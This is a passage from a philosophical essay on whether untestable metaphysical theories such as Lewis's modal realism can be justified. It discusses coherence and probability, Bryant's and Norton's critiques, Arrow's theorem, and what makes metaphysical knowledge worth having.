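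Lewis thought that philosophers should work out which combinations of views withstand examination, and that each of us then has to choose one. Philosophers have found many results about which combinations do, and these resemble theorems that depend on a disputed axiom. But mathematicians who disagree about the axiom of choice can still agree that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, whereas philosophers who choose different combinations of views about composition still disagree about whether there is a wall in the garden, which is what they wanted to know.

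## Does coherence give a reason to believe a philosophical theory?

In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), David Lewis defended his own choice among the combinations of views that withstand examination. Most philosophers find that choice very hard to believe. Lewis argued for it by comparing it to set theory, where mathematicians also accept an enormous number of things because this makes their subject simpler and more unified.

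### Lewis's worlds

According to Lewis's theory, modal realism, every way a world could be is a way some real world is. For example, he thinks a garden wall could have been a foot taller because there is another world, as real as ours, in which a wall very like it is a foot taller. Some of these worlds, he thinks, contain talking donkeys. No world is at any distance from another in space or time, and nothing in one world affects anything in another. Nobody could observe a second world, so the theory is untestable in principle.

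Between about 1890 and 1920, mathematicians showed that they could define the vocabulary of arithmetic, geometry and calculus in terms of sets and derive the accepted theorems from the axioms of set theory. Butterfield, in *The Multiverse*, counts this among the greatest transformations in the history of mathematics. Set theory has only one basic notion, membership, so anyone who accepts a vast universe of sets can do without separate basic notions of number, line and triangle. Bricker (2014), in *David Lewis*, explains that Lewis thought philosophers could similarly reduce their unexplained notions by accepting enough possible worlds. Lewis called the hypothesis that these worlds exist "serviceable" and took this as evidence that it is true.

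He mainly wanted to explain necessity and possibility. On his account, "necessarily, all swans are birds" means that all swans are birds in every world, and "there could be blue swans" means that there are blue swans in some world. This explains why certain inferences are valid, using only the ordinary logic of "all", "some" and "not". For example, if blue swans are impossible, then no world contains one, so every world lacks them, which means that necessarily there are none.

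Claims about a particular thing are harder to explain, because each thing exists in only one world. Lewis said that the wall could have been taller if it has a taller *counterpart*, a thing in another world that closely resembles it in the ways that matter. Which resemblances matter can depend on how we describe the thing. This helps defend Gibbard's view that a statue and its clay can be one thing. When we ask what could have happened to the statue, we look for counterparts that are statues, and when we ask about the clay, we look for lumps. So Lewis could say that the clay would have survived squashing and the statue would not, even though they are one thing.

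He also defined a world without using the word "possible", because he wanted to explain possibility rather than assume it. A world consists of things that are all at some distance from one another in space or time, and it includes everything at any distance from them. We can observe that someone is human but not that she is necessarily human, and Lewis thought that a notion so far from observation should be explained.

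### What the worlds cost

Lewis said that other philosophers often met his theory with an "incredulous stare", and he took this seriously as a disadvantage of the theory. Robert Adams asked what is wrong with doing evil if the same evil will happen in some other world whatever we do. Lewis answered that we should not be the ones who cause it. Lewis's definition of a world also raises a problem. Two regions of space with no spatial relation to each other would count as two worlds, so one world could not consist of two disconnected spaces, though many people think our own world could have been like that.

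The most serious worry is that we may be able to get the same benefits while believing in less. Butterfield notes that Lewis conceded this for most of the benefits. Suppose we replace other worlds with complete and consistent descriptions of how a world might be. Then "there could be blue swans" is true if one of these descriptions includes blue swans, and we only have to believe in the descriptions.

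Lewis had two objections to treating possible worlds as consistent descriptions. First, "Some bachelors are married" contains no contradiction that formal logic can detect, yet no description of a possible world should include it. So "consistent" has to mean something like "possibly true", and possibility is what we wanted to explain. Second, there could have been fundamental physical properties that nothing in our world has, and we have no names for them. A description can include "there is some unfamiliar property", but then the same description has to stand for many different possibilities.

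Pigden and Entwisle's *Spread Worlds, Plenitude and Modal Realism* sums up Lewis's approach to choosing between philosophical theories as asking whether "the price is right". Lewis thought that philosophical theories are rarely refuted, so critics can usually only show that a theory has more drawbacks or fewer benefits than it seemed to have. In arguing against treating possible worlds as descriptions, he tried to meet a condition like Russell's, that we should know of no equally plausible way for the data to be true if the principle is false. Many philosophers who use possible worlds think he failed, and would rather accept an unexplained notion of possibility than the existence of talking donkeys.

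### Is a useful theory more likely to be true?

Other worlds never affect us, which raises the question of how we could know anything about them. Lewis answered that sets and numbers don't affect us either, yet we know a great deal about them. He thought it would be hubris for philosophers to reform mathematics to fit their theories of knowledge.

Brian Skyrms objected that numbers are abstract, while Lewis's worlds are as concrete as ours. Lewis's reply appears in a passage set as an exercise in UC Santa Cruz's *Philosophy 190* (2014). He agreed that some knowledge requires causal contact, but he thought this was true only of facts that could have been otherwise. There might have been no wall in the garden, so we have to look to know that there is one. But on his theory, which worlds exist could not have been otherwise.

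Bueno and Shalkowski (2000), in *A Plea for a Modal Realist Epistemology*, think that the comparison relies on two different meanings of "mathematical knowledge". Nobody doubts that mathematicians know how to prove theorems and solve equations, but Field could agree with that and still deny that there are any numbers. Lewis needs the stronger claim that we have knowledge of objects outside space and time, which is about as controversial as his worlds. So the comparison should only persuade people who already believe in such objects that they can't reject modal realism merely because other worlds are out of reach.

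They also question the inference that a serviceable theory is true. A theory that explains more usually makes more claims, so it has more chances to be wrong. Whether a theory is the most useful one available also depends on which others we have thought of. If we have only an axe head, a newspaper and a lawn mower, the axe head is the best tool for driving in a nail, but a hammer would be better.

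Bueno and Shalkowski illustrate this with two people in a reality without any mathematical objects. One has clever colleagues who have worked out how to do mathematics without such objects, and the other has no such colleagues. By Lewis's standards, the second person should believe in mathematical objects, although there are none. Bueno and Shalkowski conclude that usefulness is not enough, because evidence for a theory should depend in some way on whether the theory is true. Lewis could object that this requirement makes little sense for truths that could not have been otherwise. They accept this point, but they still want to know how his method could be reliable.

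Bricker believes in Lewis's worlds but rejects this argument for them. He thinks that our preference for simple and unified theories is no better a guide to what exists than our old wish to be at the centre of the universe. In mathematics, clumsy and fruitless theories disappear from the textbooks because they aren't useful enough to keep, but nobody concludes that they are false.

Bricker allows that useful scientific theories may often be true, because scientists also select them for their fit with observed causes and regularities. Simplicity can be useful in science for a similar reason. A law with few adjustable numbers makes sharper predictions than one with many, so it gains more support when its predictions come true. Modal realism makes no predictions, so it can't gain support in this way.

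### Bryant's tests

Lewis thought a good theory had to have many advantages at once. In *Keep the chickens cooped*, Amanda Bryant examines the usual advantages one by one. She criticises what she calls free range metaphysics, in which science plays hardly any part. One of her examples is Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on statues and clay. Thomson argues from everyday judgements, for example that a car is still the same car after we replace a windscreen wiper.

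Bryant asks how much each requirement rules out and whether meeting it gives us reason to believe a theory. She assumes that there is a single consistent set of metaphysical facts to discover.

Infinitely many statements are consistent with any given statement, and requiring consistency does not help in choosing what to put into a theory. To show that consistency also gives no reason for belief, Bryant imagines a theory on which the world contains a single apple and nothing else. The theory has no contradictions, but we can see that it is false by looking around. It is not meant to resemble serious metaphysics, and unlike theories of composition, it is refuted by observation. An untestable theory is worse off, because if it is consistent but false, nobody can find that out by looking.

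**Simplicity.** William of Ockham's razor is the principle that we should not suppose there are more things than necessary, but philosophers disagree about what is necessary. Someone who thinks we need non-existent objects to explain how people can think about Sherlock Holmes will include them. Karen Bennett has compared simplifying to a see-saw, because a theory with fewer objects needs more properties. The "never" answer, for example, does without walls but needs the property of being arranged like a wall. Even if we read the razor strictly, simplicity is no sign of truth, because few theories are simpler than the apple theory.

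Requiring **fit with intuition** finally rules out the apple. But Bryant cites studies in which people's philosophical judgements varied with their culture, the wording of the question, the order of the examples and even feelings of disgust. She also doubts that evolution would have given us reliable judgements about the deep structure of reality, because such judgements had no bearing on survival.

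Her other argument is that such judgements have a poor record. Philosophers once thought space had to obey Euclid's geometry. Students have to unlearn the ideas that heat is a substance that flows in and out of things and that moving objects carry a force that gradually runs out. Scientists make mistakes too, but Bryant thinks intuition fails regularly, not just occasionally.

The record of failed intuitions is less damaging than it looks. Science has also confirmed many intuitions, which people tend not to list because they are unsurprising. Most of the failures are about heat, motion and living things, and it isn't clear that someone who is wrong about heat will be wrong about parts and wholes. But a record requires an independent way of checking intuitions, and nobody has one for parts and wholes, so intuitions about them have no record of success either.

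**Explanatory power.** A demon who causes all my experiences would explain every one of them, so to rule him out we have to say that he is implausible given what we already know. Bryant examines several accounts of what makes an explanation good and finds that each relies on background beliefs in this way. In free range metaphysics, these beliefs are everyday rather than scientific, so we again rely on intuition about what is plausible.

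Bryant concludes that even a theory that meets all four requirements has very little support, and that an enormous range of theories could meet them. She regards the lasting disagreements in metaphysics as a symptom of this. She doesn't want philosophers to give up the subject, but she thinks they are deceiving themselves if they believe they are producing justified theories of reality. This criticism applies to Lewis's theory too, and she extends it to philosophers who say they are only describing what is possible, since scientists have often discovered that supposedly impossible things happen.

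Bryant points out in *Epistemic Infrastructure for a Scientific Metaphysics* that a weak requirement can still be a good one. A nightclub should keep out people with weapons, but if this is its only rule, it will not be very exclusive. Similarly, we should require theories to be consistent and then add stricter requirements.

### Does Bryant's argument apply to mathematics?

Bryant gives two reasons for treating pure mathematicians differently from metaphysicians, even though pure mathematicians also value consistency, simplicity and explanatory power. She gives them in a footnote and says she has no room to defend them. The first is that pure mathematicians work from the armchair without much constraint from empirical beliefs, whereas metaphysicians rely on everyday empirical beliefs whenever they judge explanations. The second is that metaphysicians make substantive claims about the world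 and pure mathematicians don't.

The point about claims is much more important. Structural axioms that don't fit the wall are not mistaken, but someone who says there is no wall is mistaken if there is one. The point about empirical beliefs helps Bryant less, because contact with experience would normally be an advantage. She has to add that everyday beliefs provide the wrong kind of contact.

Baron could accept both of her reasons, since he claims only that metaphysicians know what various models are like. But Bryant would warn him not to infer that the models describe genuine possibilities.

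Bryant hopes that science will supply the missing constraints. Arroyo and Arenhart (2022), in *The epistemic value of metaphysics*, reply that metaphysics tied to science currently does no better by her own standards. Their example is whether quantum particles are individual objects, which quantum mechanics leaves open. Matteo Morganti scored the rival theories on virtues such as simplicity. So although the question comes from physics, he chose between the answers in roughly the way that Bryant rejects.

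Physics cannot easily rule out an answer either. Many philosophers thought that quantum mechanics had refuted the principle that no two things share all their properties. Others then saved a weaker version, and some now defend the original principle.

Arroyo and Arenhart think that even a final theory of physics might leave such questions open. They also point out that merely mentioning science is a very easy test to pass. E. J. Lowe discussed quantum particles in his metaphysics, but he thought metaphysics comes first and did not treat physics as evidence for it. Arroyo and Arenhart conclude that Bryant must either accept that both kinds of metaphysics lack support or allow that both have some.

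This is a good objection to the idea that metaphysics automatically gets support from the science it discusses. It is a weaker defence of free range metaphysics, though they don't offer it as one. They accept that science can at least rule out some metaphysical views that are incompatible with it, but all our evidence about particles is compatible with all three answers about the wall.

### Coherence and isolation

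However, weak evidence can add up. A detective who doesn't much trust any of her witnesses may still believe a story that several of them tell independently. So a defender of metaphysics could say that Bryant is wrong to examine the requirements separately, because a theory is supported by how its parts and our judgements fit together.

Treating coherence as a reason to believe a philosophical theory resembles coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together rather than by resting on a foundation. Reflective equilibrium is a method for achieving this fit. The best-known objection to coherentism, the isolation objection, is that a set of beliefs could fit together perfectly and have nothing to do with the world. Moritz Schlick complained in the 1930s that if coherence were the test of truth, we would have to believe a well-constructed fairy tale as readily as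 a historical report.

Laurence BonJour, a philosopher who defended coherentism in 1985, answered that a system of beliefs must also incorporate observations. We don't choose what we observe, so if a system stays coherent for a long time as new observations arrive, the best explanation may be that it is roughly true. He later gave up coherentism for other reasons. His answer is reasonable for beliefs about the weather, but a theory that is untestable in principle stays coherent whatever we observe. Its defenders need a substitute for observation, and the obvious candidate is intuition.

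### When do witnesses add up?

Whether intuitions can play this part depends on what makes the detective's witnesses convincing. Suppose that a claim has a probability of 0.1 before anyone speaks. Each witness will report it with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. After one report, we compare the two ways in which we could have heard it:

- The claim is true and the witness reports it: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.
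- The claim is false and the witness reports it anyway: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

The probability that the claim is true is now 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. If a second witness independently reports the same thing, we multiply 0.08 by 0.8 and 0.18 by 0.2. This gives 0.064 and 0.036, so the probability rises to 0.64. Neither report alone would make the claim more likely than not, but the two together do.

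If the second witness simply repeats the first, we learn nothing from him, and the probability stays at 0.31. Suppose instead that he tosses a coin to decide whether to copy the first witness or speak for himself. He then agrees with the first witness with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, so their agreement raises the probability to 0.4. Finally, suppose that the witnesses are no better than chance, so they are as likely to report the claim if it is false as if it is true. Then the two products always keep the same proportions, and the probability stays at 0.1.

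| Evidence | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|
| No reports | 0.10 |
| One report | 0.31 |
| Two independent reports | 0.64 |
| Three independent reports | 0.88 |
| Two reports, the second copied half the time | 0.40 |
| Two reports, the second always copied | 0.31 |
| Any number of reports no better than chance | 0.10 |

So agreement can turn weak support into strong support, but it can't create support where there was none.

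A philosophical system consists of different claims that support one another. Coherentists want to say that, other things being equal, the more coherent of two systems is more likely to be true. In 2003 Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that if coherence depends only on how probable the claims are, separately and together, then no measure of coherence makes this true in general.

A numerical example shows why. Suppose two stories each contain three claims, with one independent witness for each claim. Each story has a 0.1 probability of being entirely true. In story A, the probability that exactly one claim is false is 0.3, and the probability that all three are false is 0.6. In story B, the probability that exactly one claim is false is 0.1, and the probability that exactly two are false is 0.8.

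With the witnesses we had before, each false claim makes the set of reports four times less likely. So we divide the probability of each possibility by four for every false claim in it:

- Story A: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3/4 + 0.6/64), or about 0.54.
- Story B: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1/4 + 0.8/16), or about 0.57.

Now replace them with worse witnesses, who report a false claim with probability 0.4. Each false claim then makes the reports only twice as unlikely:

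- Story A: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3/2 + 0.6/8), or about 0.31.
- Story B: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.1/2 + 0.8/4), or about 0.29.

Story B is more likely to be true with the better witnesses, and story A is more likely with the worse ones. But changing the witnesses doesn't change how the claims in each story fit together. So whichever story we call more coherent, some witnesses would make it the less likely one.

In *Against Coherence* (2005), Erik Olsson proved a related theorem that on any informative measure of coherence, greater coherence doesn't always bring a higher probability of truth, even when the witnesses are independent and equally trustworthy. In his simplest case, two witnesses say the same thing, and we don't know whether each is reliable or guessing. If the claim was unlikely to begin with, their agreement is less likely to be chance, so we trust them more. But an unlikely claim also needs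 more evidence, so the two effects work against each other.

The theorems don't imply that coherence is worthless. The detective is still right to be impressed when independent witnesses agree. But how impressed she should be depends on the witnesses as well as their story.

### Are intuitions good witnesses?

Nearly everyone who looks at the garden judges that there is a wall. By the calculation above, their agreement makes a wall more probable only if they are more likely to make this judgement when there is a wall than when there are only particles arranged like one. As far as anyone can tell, they would be just as sure either way. If so, they are no better than chance on this question, and their judgements don't change the probability, however many people agree.

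One could reply that "there is a wall" just means that some particles have the right arrangement. The judgement that there is a wall would then be highly reliable, but it would no longer bear on the dispute, because everyone in the dispute agrees about the arrangement.

Someone might think instead that intuition is slightly better than chance, perhaps because we grasp something about what it is to be a thing. Suppose that people make a judgement with probability 0.55 if it is true and 0.45 if it is false. If thirty people independently make that judgement, its probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.98. So a defender of intuition only has to show that each person's intuition is slightly reliable, if there are enough independent judges.

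People who share intuitions about composition are probably not independent. They have similar brains and similar languages, and philosophers have often read the same books. The studies that Bryant cites don't prove that intuitions are worthless, because people who are easily influenced may still know something. But if the wording of a question pushes a whole audience in the same direction, their agreement is partly like that of people who copied each other.

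The same doubts apply to mathematicians' intuitions about infinite sets, which depend a good deal on training, but not to most of what mathematicians do. If two people separately multiply 41 by 41 and both get 1681, it is very unlikely that they made the same mistake. We also know from other calculations that people who multiply carefully are usually right. This is why mathematicians learn more by checking one another's work than philosophers learn about composition by discovering that they share an intuition.

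### Popper on criticising what we cannot refute

If neither observation nor coherence can show that a philosophical theory is true, there may seem to be no point in arguing about it. Popper considered this problem in a 1958 essay on the status of science and metaphysics. He pointed out that an irrefutable theory can be false. One of his examples was determinism, the view that the past fixes the future completely. He thought determinism and its denial were both irrefutable, but they can't both be true.

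Popper proposed treating a theory as an attempt to solve a problem. We can then ask whether it solves the problem, whether it does so better than its rivals, and whether it merely shifts the problem. We can also ask whether it is simple and fruitful, and whether it conflicts with theories we need for other problems.

The three answers about composition are attempts to say when several things make up a further thing. The theory that they do so only on Tuesdays is consistent, but it does badly by Popper's standards because it solves nothing and raises the new problem of what is special about Tuesdays.

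Lewis raised a more interesting difficulty for the "sometimes" answer. Suppose that we move scattered bricks together a hair's breadth at a time until they form a wall. If they make up something at the end but not at the beginning, then some step must add one more thing to the world. It is hard to believe that moving a brick by a hair's breadth could do this. If it is instead vague when the wall begins to exist, then it must also be vague how many things there are. Lewis thought that this made no sense, since we can state how many things there are using only logical words such as "some", "not" and "the same as". Peter van Inwagen, who proposed that only living things have parts, accepts that existence can be vague.

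The "never" answer avoids the difficulty, because moving the bricks never adds a new object. It also removes the puzzle about the statue and the clay, since it implies that neither exists. Part of the problem remains, because it can be vague whether particles are arranged like a wall, but this vagueness does less harm because it only concerns how we use a phrase. A more serious problem is that the answer seems to imply that there are no people, and so no one who believes it. And if matter turned out to have no smallest parts, its defenders would struggle to say what exists at all.

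The "always" answer also avoids the difficulty, because the bricks make up something wherever they are. It keeps people and walls, but it also implies that there are odd objects, such as the one made up of a brick and the Moon. It fits well with modal realism, because a Lewisian world is the sum of all the things that are at some distance from one another, and the "always" answer guarantees that such sums exist. But Lewis developed these views together and could adjust each to suit the other, so their fit supports his system only for someone who already has a reason to believe part of it.

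Criticism of this kind eliminates the Tuesday theory and makes "sometimes" harder to defend, although the judgement about whether a tiny difference in distance can matter is another intuition. It does not decide between "always" and "never". This would not have troubled Popper, who denied that even a successful scientific theory becomes probable. He asked only which theory has stood up best to criticism so far, and philosophers still disagree about that in the case of composition.

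## Is an untestable theory worth having for its own sake?

Even if nobody ever finds out whether the bricks in the garden make up a wall, philosophers who argued about it might still have learned something else, such as how things could be, what a certain model of parts and wholes is like, or which claims follow from which. Baron's defence of metaphysics needs at least one of these to be real knowledge worth having.

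### What might be the case

Bertrand Russell defended philosophy in this way in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). In a passage that Baron quotes, Russell admitted that philosophers cannot tell us with certainty which answers are true, but he thought that the possibilities they suggest free our thoughts from "the tyranny of custom". We end up less sure of what things are but know much more about what they may be. Most people, for example, have never considered that walls might not exist.

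Baron uses "may be" in the weaker of two senses. A statement is possible in this sense, which he calls epistemic, if it is consistent with what scientists and metaphysicians know between them. "Always" and "never" are both possible in this sense, but in a way, so was Pólya's conjecture in 1950. For all any mathematician knew then, the even group might never take the lead, yet there was no way for this to be true. Many metaphysicians think that the right answer about composition could not have been otherwise. If so, at least one of "always" and "never" is possible only in the sense that we can't rule it out, and knowing that it is possible is mostly knowing how ignorant we are.

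E. J. Lowe had the stronger meaning in mind. In a passage that Norton (2026) quotes in *Against Metaphysics*, Lowe says that metaphysics, like mathematics, has a non-empirical subject matter. In his view, metaphysicians chart which kinds of things could exist and which of them could exist together, and scientists then use observations to find out, tentatively, which of these possibilities is actual. He thought metaphysics has to come before physics because observations can support a theory only if we are already entitled to regard what it describes as possible.

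John Norton, a philosopher of physics, replies that people who set experience aside have only logical consistency to go on, and too many things are consistent. We can conceive of a world in which the past fixes everything that happens later, one in which every regularity so far has been a coincidence, and any number in between. Like Bryant, Norton doubts that simplicity or explanatory power can narrow the choice. He thinks they are good guides only when they stand in for facts about a particular subject that we have learned from experience.

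So Lowe's chart is either enormous or drawn by people who declare some consistent things impossible, and Norton thinks such people have often been wrong. Newton called it a great absurdity that one body could act on another across empty space, but by the end of the nineteenth century the best evidence suggested that gravity worked this way. Einstein's theory later got rid of action at a distance, so Newton's hunch was better than this suggests. A clearer case is the idea that causes must fix their effects. In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote that we could not be permanently satisfied with treating radioactive decay as a matter of chance. By 1959 he had changed his mind, because he had seen others learn to think without this requirement and had learned to do so himself.

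The philosopher D. H. Mellor argued from the nature of causation that nothing can travel back in time. Gödel's solutions of Einstein's equations contain paths that lead back in time, but Mellor answered that this shows only that general relativity doesn't rule them out. Norton thinks the physicists have done much more than Mellor allows, because they can say what we would observe if we lived in such a universe. In Gödel's universe, we would see matter rotating around us, but we don't.

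On Norton's own account, something is possible relative to a body of evidence if the evidence positively allows it, and necessary if the evidence compels it. Even very strong evidence can mislead, so something necessary in this sense can still be false. The evidence for the conservation of energy is as strong as any we have, yet in 1948 Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold proposed a theory of the universe in which a little new matter keeps appearing from nothing.

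Norton also gives up the usual principle that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary. He compares strong evidence to a telegraph station that reports a signal correctly 99% of the time. If a second station relays the first one's report, the probability that the report is correct falls to about 98%, and after 69 stations it is below 50%. Evidence that there is evidence for something is similarly weaker than the evidence itself.

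This notion of possibility is useful, but it isn't quite Lowe's. Once we have measured the garden wall, our evidence rules out its being a foot taller, yet it could have been. Norton can answer that a taller wall is possible relative to a smaller body of evidence, such as what we know about bricklaying in general. That works well for the wall's height, but none of our evidence bears on whether the bricks could fail to make up a wall, so on Norton's account only logical possibility is left. Lowe's defenders would have to explain how they can know more than that, and the previous section's doubts about intuition apply to their explanation.

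### What a model is like

L. A. Paul, by contrast, says that scientists find out what causes what, while metaphysicians ask what causation is. Paul takes a metaphysical theory to be a class of models. Each model has variables that stand for things such as events, and relations between them, such as one event happening before another or depending on it.

A small model of Suzy and Billy has one variable for Suzy's throw, one for Billy's and one for the breaking of the bottle. The bottle breaks if at least one of them throws. Under a simple theory of causation, cruder than Lewis's, one event causes another if and only if the second would not have happened without the first. If both of them throw, the bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, and also without Billy's, so under this theory neither throw causes it to break in the model. Anyone can check this, whatever they think causation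 is.

Paul thinks that by weighing theoretical virtues we can also find out which models are accurate, but Baron's defence doesn't rely on this.

Norton doubts that models of causation all describe a single thing. Forces accelerate bodies, voltages drive currents, aspirin reduces fever, and selective pressures change species. Philosophers and scientists have looked for something that all such cases share, first saying that causes determine their effects and later that causes make their effects more probable. Norton thinks each proposal failed as scientists discovered new kinds of dependence. He suspects that nothing of substance remains if we ignore the differences between the cases. He does find causal labels useful, because a doctor who knows that aspirin causes a fever to fall knows how to treat one.

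This would not make the model of Suzy and Billy wrong, but it would change what we learn from it. Baron says that models of causation may use mathematics but differ from pure mathematics because they are about causation. If causation has no general nature, the models still have the properties we worked out, but they no longer represent a single feature of the world. Studying them would then be much more like studying pure mathematics than Baron intends.

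### If these axioms, then this theorem

We learned from the model that if causes are just events without which the effect would not have happened, then neither throw broke the bottle. Even Norton leaves room for conditional knowledge of this kind. He accepts that philosophers can work out by thought alone what it takes for something to fall under a concept, but he says they learn nothing about the world this way until experience shows that the concept applies to something.

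On one view, mathematicians only ever know what follows from their axioms. Russell defended a version of this view in 1903, and Putnam later named it "if-thenism". According to if-thenists, mathematicians who prove Pythagoras' theorem discover that if Euclid's axioms are true of some things, the theorem is true of them too, rather than discovering a fact about triangles in physical space.

The biologist Jerry Coyne defends a similar view in *Can mathematics and philosophy produce (propositional) truth?* (2025), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True. He calls a statement a propositional truth if it accurately describes something in the world, and he argues that neither mathematicians nor philosophers can establish such truths by reasoning alone. Pythagoras' theorem, for example, fails on curved surfaces. A triangle on a globe that runs from the North Pole down to the equator, a quarter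 of the way around the equator, and back up to the pole has three right angles and three equal sides, so the squares of two sides add up to twice the square of the third.

Coyne says the same about philosophy. "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" imply that Socrates is mortal, but we know only from observation that the first two statements are true. Coyne holds this view tentatively, and he is more willing to change his mind about mathematics than about philosophy. He considers both indispensable tools.

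One of Coyne's readers objected that the conclusion about Socrates is still a new truth about the world, which we reached by logic. That is fair, and we often extend what we have observed by reasoning this way. But the reasoning needs at least one premise about the world, and nobody has found an observation that supplies one for the question about the wall.

If-thenism fits some parts of mathematics better than others. Everything follows from contradictory axioms, so "if Frege's axioms are true, then 2 + 2 = 5" is as correct as any theorem about triangles. To explain why nobody cares about it, an if-thenist has to say that Frege's axioms are inconsistent, which is a claim without an "if". Arithmetic is also a poor fit, because people who multiply 41 by 41 don't seem to be assuming anything. The view fits geometry and the more remote parts of set theory much better. That is enough for the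 comparison with philosophy, because mathematicians clearly value many results that have an "if" in them.

#### Arrow's theorem

Philosophers have long asked whether there is such a thing as what a group wants, over and above what each member wants. Suppose three people vote on three options, a, b and c. The first ranks them a, b, c; the second b, c, a; and the third c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The majority's preferences run in a loop, so they don't amount to a ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed this in the eighteenth century.

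Around 1950 the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other rule could do better. The rule has to turn any collection of individual rankings into a ranking for the group, in which ties are allowed, and it has to meet three conditions:

1. If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
2. How the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
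3. There is no dictator, meaning a person who always gets her way about every pair of options.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all three conditions. Here is a proof for two people, Ann and Bob, and three options:

1. Suppose Ann prefers a to b and Bob prefers b to a. The group ranks a at least as high as b, or else it ranks b above a. Take the first case.
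2. Suppose that Ann's full ranking is a, b, c and Bob's is b, c, a. The group ranks a at least as high as b, by line 1, and b above c, because both of them do. So it ranks a above c.
3. Ann prefers a to c here and Bob disagrees. By the second condition, Ann will get her way whenever she prefers a to c, whatever they think of b.
4. Now suppose that Ann's ranking is b, a, c and Bob's is c, b, a. The group ranks b above a, because both of them do, and a above c, by line 3. So it ranks b above c, and Ann will also get her way whenever she prefers b to c.
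5. Four more steps of this kind show that Ann gets her way about every pair, so she is a dictator.
6. In the other case, where the group ranks b above a, the same argument with the roles reversed makes Bob the dictator.

No observation could refute Arrow's theorem. If a committee seems to have a rule that meets all three conditions, someone has described the rule wrongly. But mathematicians could still check Arrow's work for errors. In 1957 Julian Blau found that the theorem as first stated was false for more than three options, and Arrow corrected his conditions.

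People still disagree about what to conclude from the theorem. Some give up the second condition, as we do when we award points for first and second places and add them up. Others want the rule to take account of how much people care, not just how they rank the options. Still others conclude that groups don't have preferences of their own. The theorem rules out a view that many people would have found attractive, that a fair rule can always turn everyone's rankings into a group ranking, but it doesn't show which of these responses is right.

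Lewis's argument about moving bricks by a hair's breadth is a looser result of the same type. It shows what we have to accept if we choose the "sometimes" answer. Philosophers who disagree about the wall can mostly agree on this, just as people with different views on voting agree about Arrow's theorem. This kind of knowledge is probably the most secure that metaphysicians have.

### Which results deserve the effort?

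Baron's simplest argument for the value of metaphysical knowledge is that all knowledge is good in itself, a point he thinks needs little discussion. But the same argument applies to knowing how many bricks are in a wall. We can also produce if-then truths endlessly, and nobody thinks we should pay people to write them all down. A defence of metaphysics has to explain why some knowledge matters more than the rest.

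The English mathematician G. H. Hardy, who was proud that his number theory had no use, tried to explain this for mathematics in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). He called a mathematical idea significant if it has a natural and illuminating connection with many other mathematical ideas. One of his examples of an insignificant fact is that 8712 and 9801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of themselves written backwards (8712 = 4 × 2178 and 9801 = 9 × 1089). This is mildly amusing, but it doesn't help us understand anything else about numbers. Hardy thought the same of chess problems, which he regarded as genuine mathematics with no bearing on the rest of the subject. But Pólya's conjecture was significant even though it was false, because the Riemann hypothesis would have followed from it.

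In 2006 the philosopher Daniel Dennett worried that a lot of philosophy is like the study of chmess, a game he invented that is just like chess except that the king can move two squares in any direction instead of one. There are as many truths about chmess as about chess, and we could discover them by pure reasoning. We could then write papers correcting other people's mistakes about chmess, and papers about those papers. Every step might be correct and difficult, but hardly anyone would have a reason to care. Dennett warned graduate students not to build a career on this kind of work. He advised them to check whether anyone outside academic philosophy could be made to care about the answers to their questions, and whether bright students new to the subject could see the point.

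The truths of chess fail Hardy's standard because they don't illuminate other mathematics, but they pass Dennett's because people play chess. Much of the theory of infinite sets passes Hardy's standard because it is closely connected with other mathematics, but fails Dennett's because it would be hard to get many outsiders to care about it. Some metaphysical questions do rather well by Dennett's standard. People who have never studied philosophy often enjoy arguing about whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced, though it is harder to interest them in whether the bricks make up a wall.

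Baron relies on Hardy's standard and argues that metaphysics is as interconnected as mathematics, since a theory of causation usually involves time, events and properties, and a theory of any of these involves others. Lewis's work on possible worlds led to new models of causation, properties and the mind, and it influenced logic and linguistics. More recently, philosophers have applied models of grounding to time, causation, composition and the relation between mind and body. Baron concedes that a lot of metaphysics has no such influence, but says the same is true of mathematics.

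Connections alone are not enough, since even results about chmess openings would bear on results about chmess endgames. Hardy also required the connections to be illuminating, which is harder to show. Norton doubts that work on grounding meets this requirement, citing the philosopher Jessica Wilson's argument that the general notion of grounding is too thin to be very informative. On this view, we learn more from the particular ways in which one thing can depend on another.

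A mathematician who uses someone else's theorem can usually take its axioms for granted, because nearly all her colleagues accept them. But a metaphysician who builds on other people's theories of time and properties gets a result that depends on two disputed assumptions, and each further borrowing can add another. So the connections Baron describes are real, but following them often leads to conclusions that fewer people have reason to accept.

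#### The potato theory of causation

Baron considers the objection that his argument would also justify absurd research. One example is the theory that one thing causes another if and only if both are potatoes. On this theory, any two potatoes cause each other, and lightning has never caused a fire. One could work the theory out rigorously and protect it from refutation, for example by denying that what lightning does to a dry tree counts as causation. We would then know a model of causation, which raises the question of whether a journal should publish it.

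Baron accepts that research on the potato theory has some value, but not much. Mathematicians are also free to study an arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0, 1 and 2, and 1 + 2 is different from 2 + 1. Few do, because it probably won't lead to anything interesting. He thinks some models in both subjects are more important to explore than others.

This is a good answer to the charge that he must treat all models alike, but it doesn't yet explain what makes one model of causation more important than another. The obvious problem with the potato theory is that nobody thinks causation could be like that. Most people who study theories of causation hope that one of them is at least roughly right, while mathematicians don't need a similar hope about their geometries. If philosophers gave up hope of discovering what causation is, they would need another reason to prefer Lewis's theory to the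 one about potatoes.

Lewis's theory agrees with our judgements in most ordinary cases, so its mistake about Suzy and Billy teaches us something about how we think of causes. We learn nothing from the potato theory's mistakes because it is wrong almost everywhere. But if Lewis's theory is valuable for what it teaches us about our own concepts, it offers something closer to the reformed metaphysics that Dyke and Maclaurin recommend than to knowledge of what causation is.

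#### Understanding without an answer

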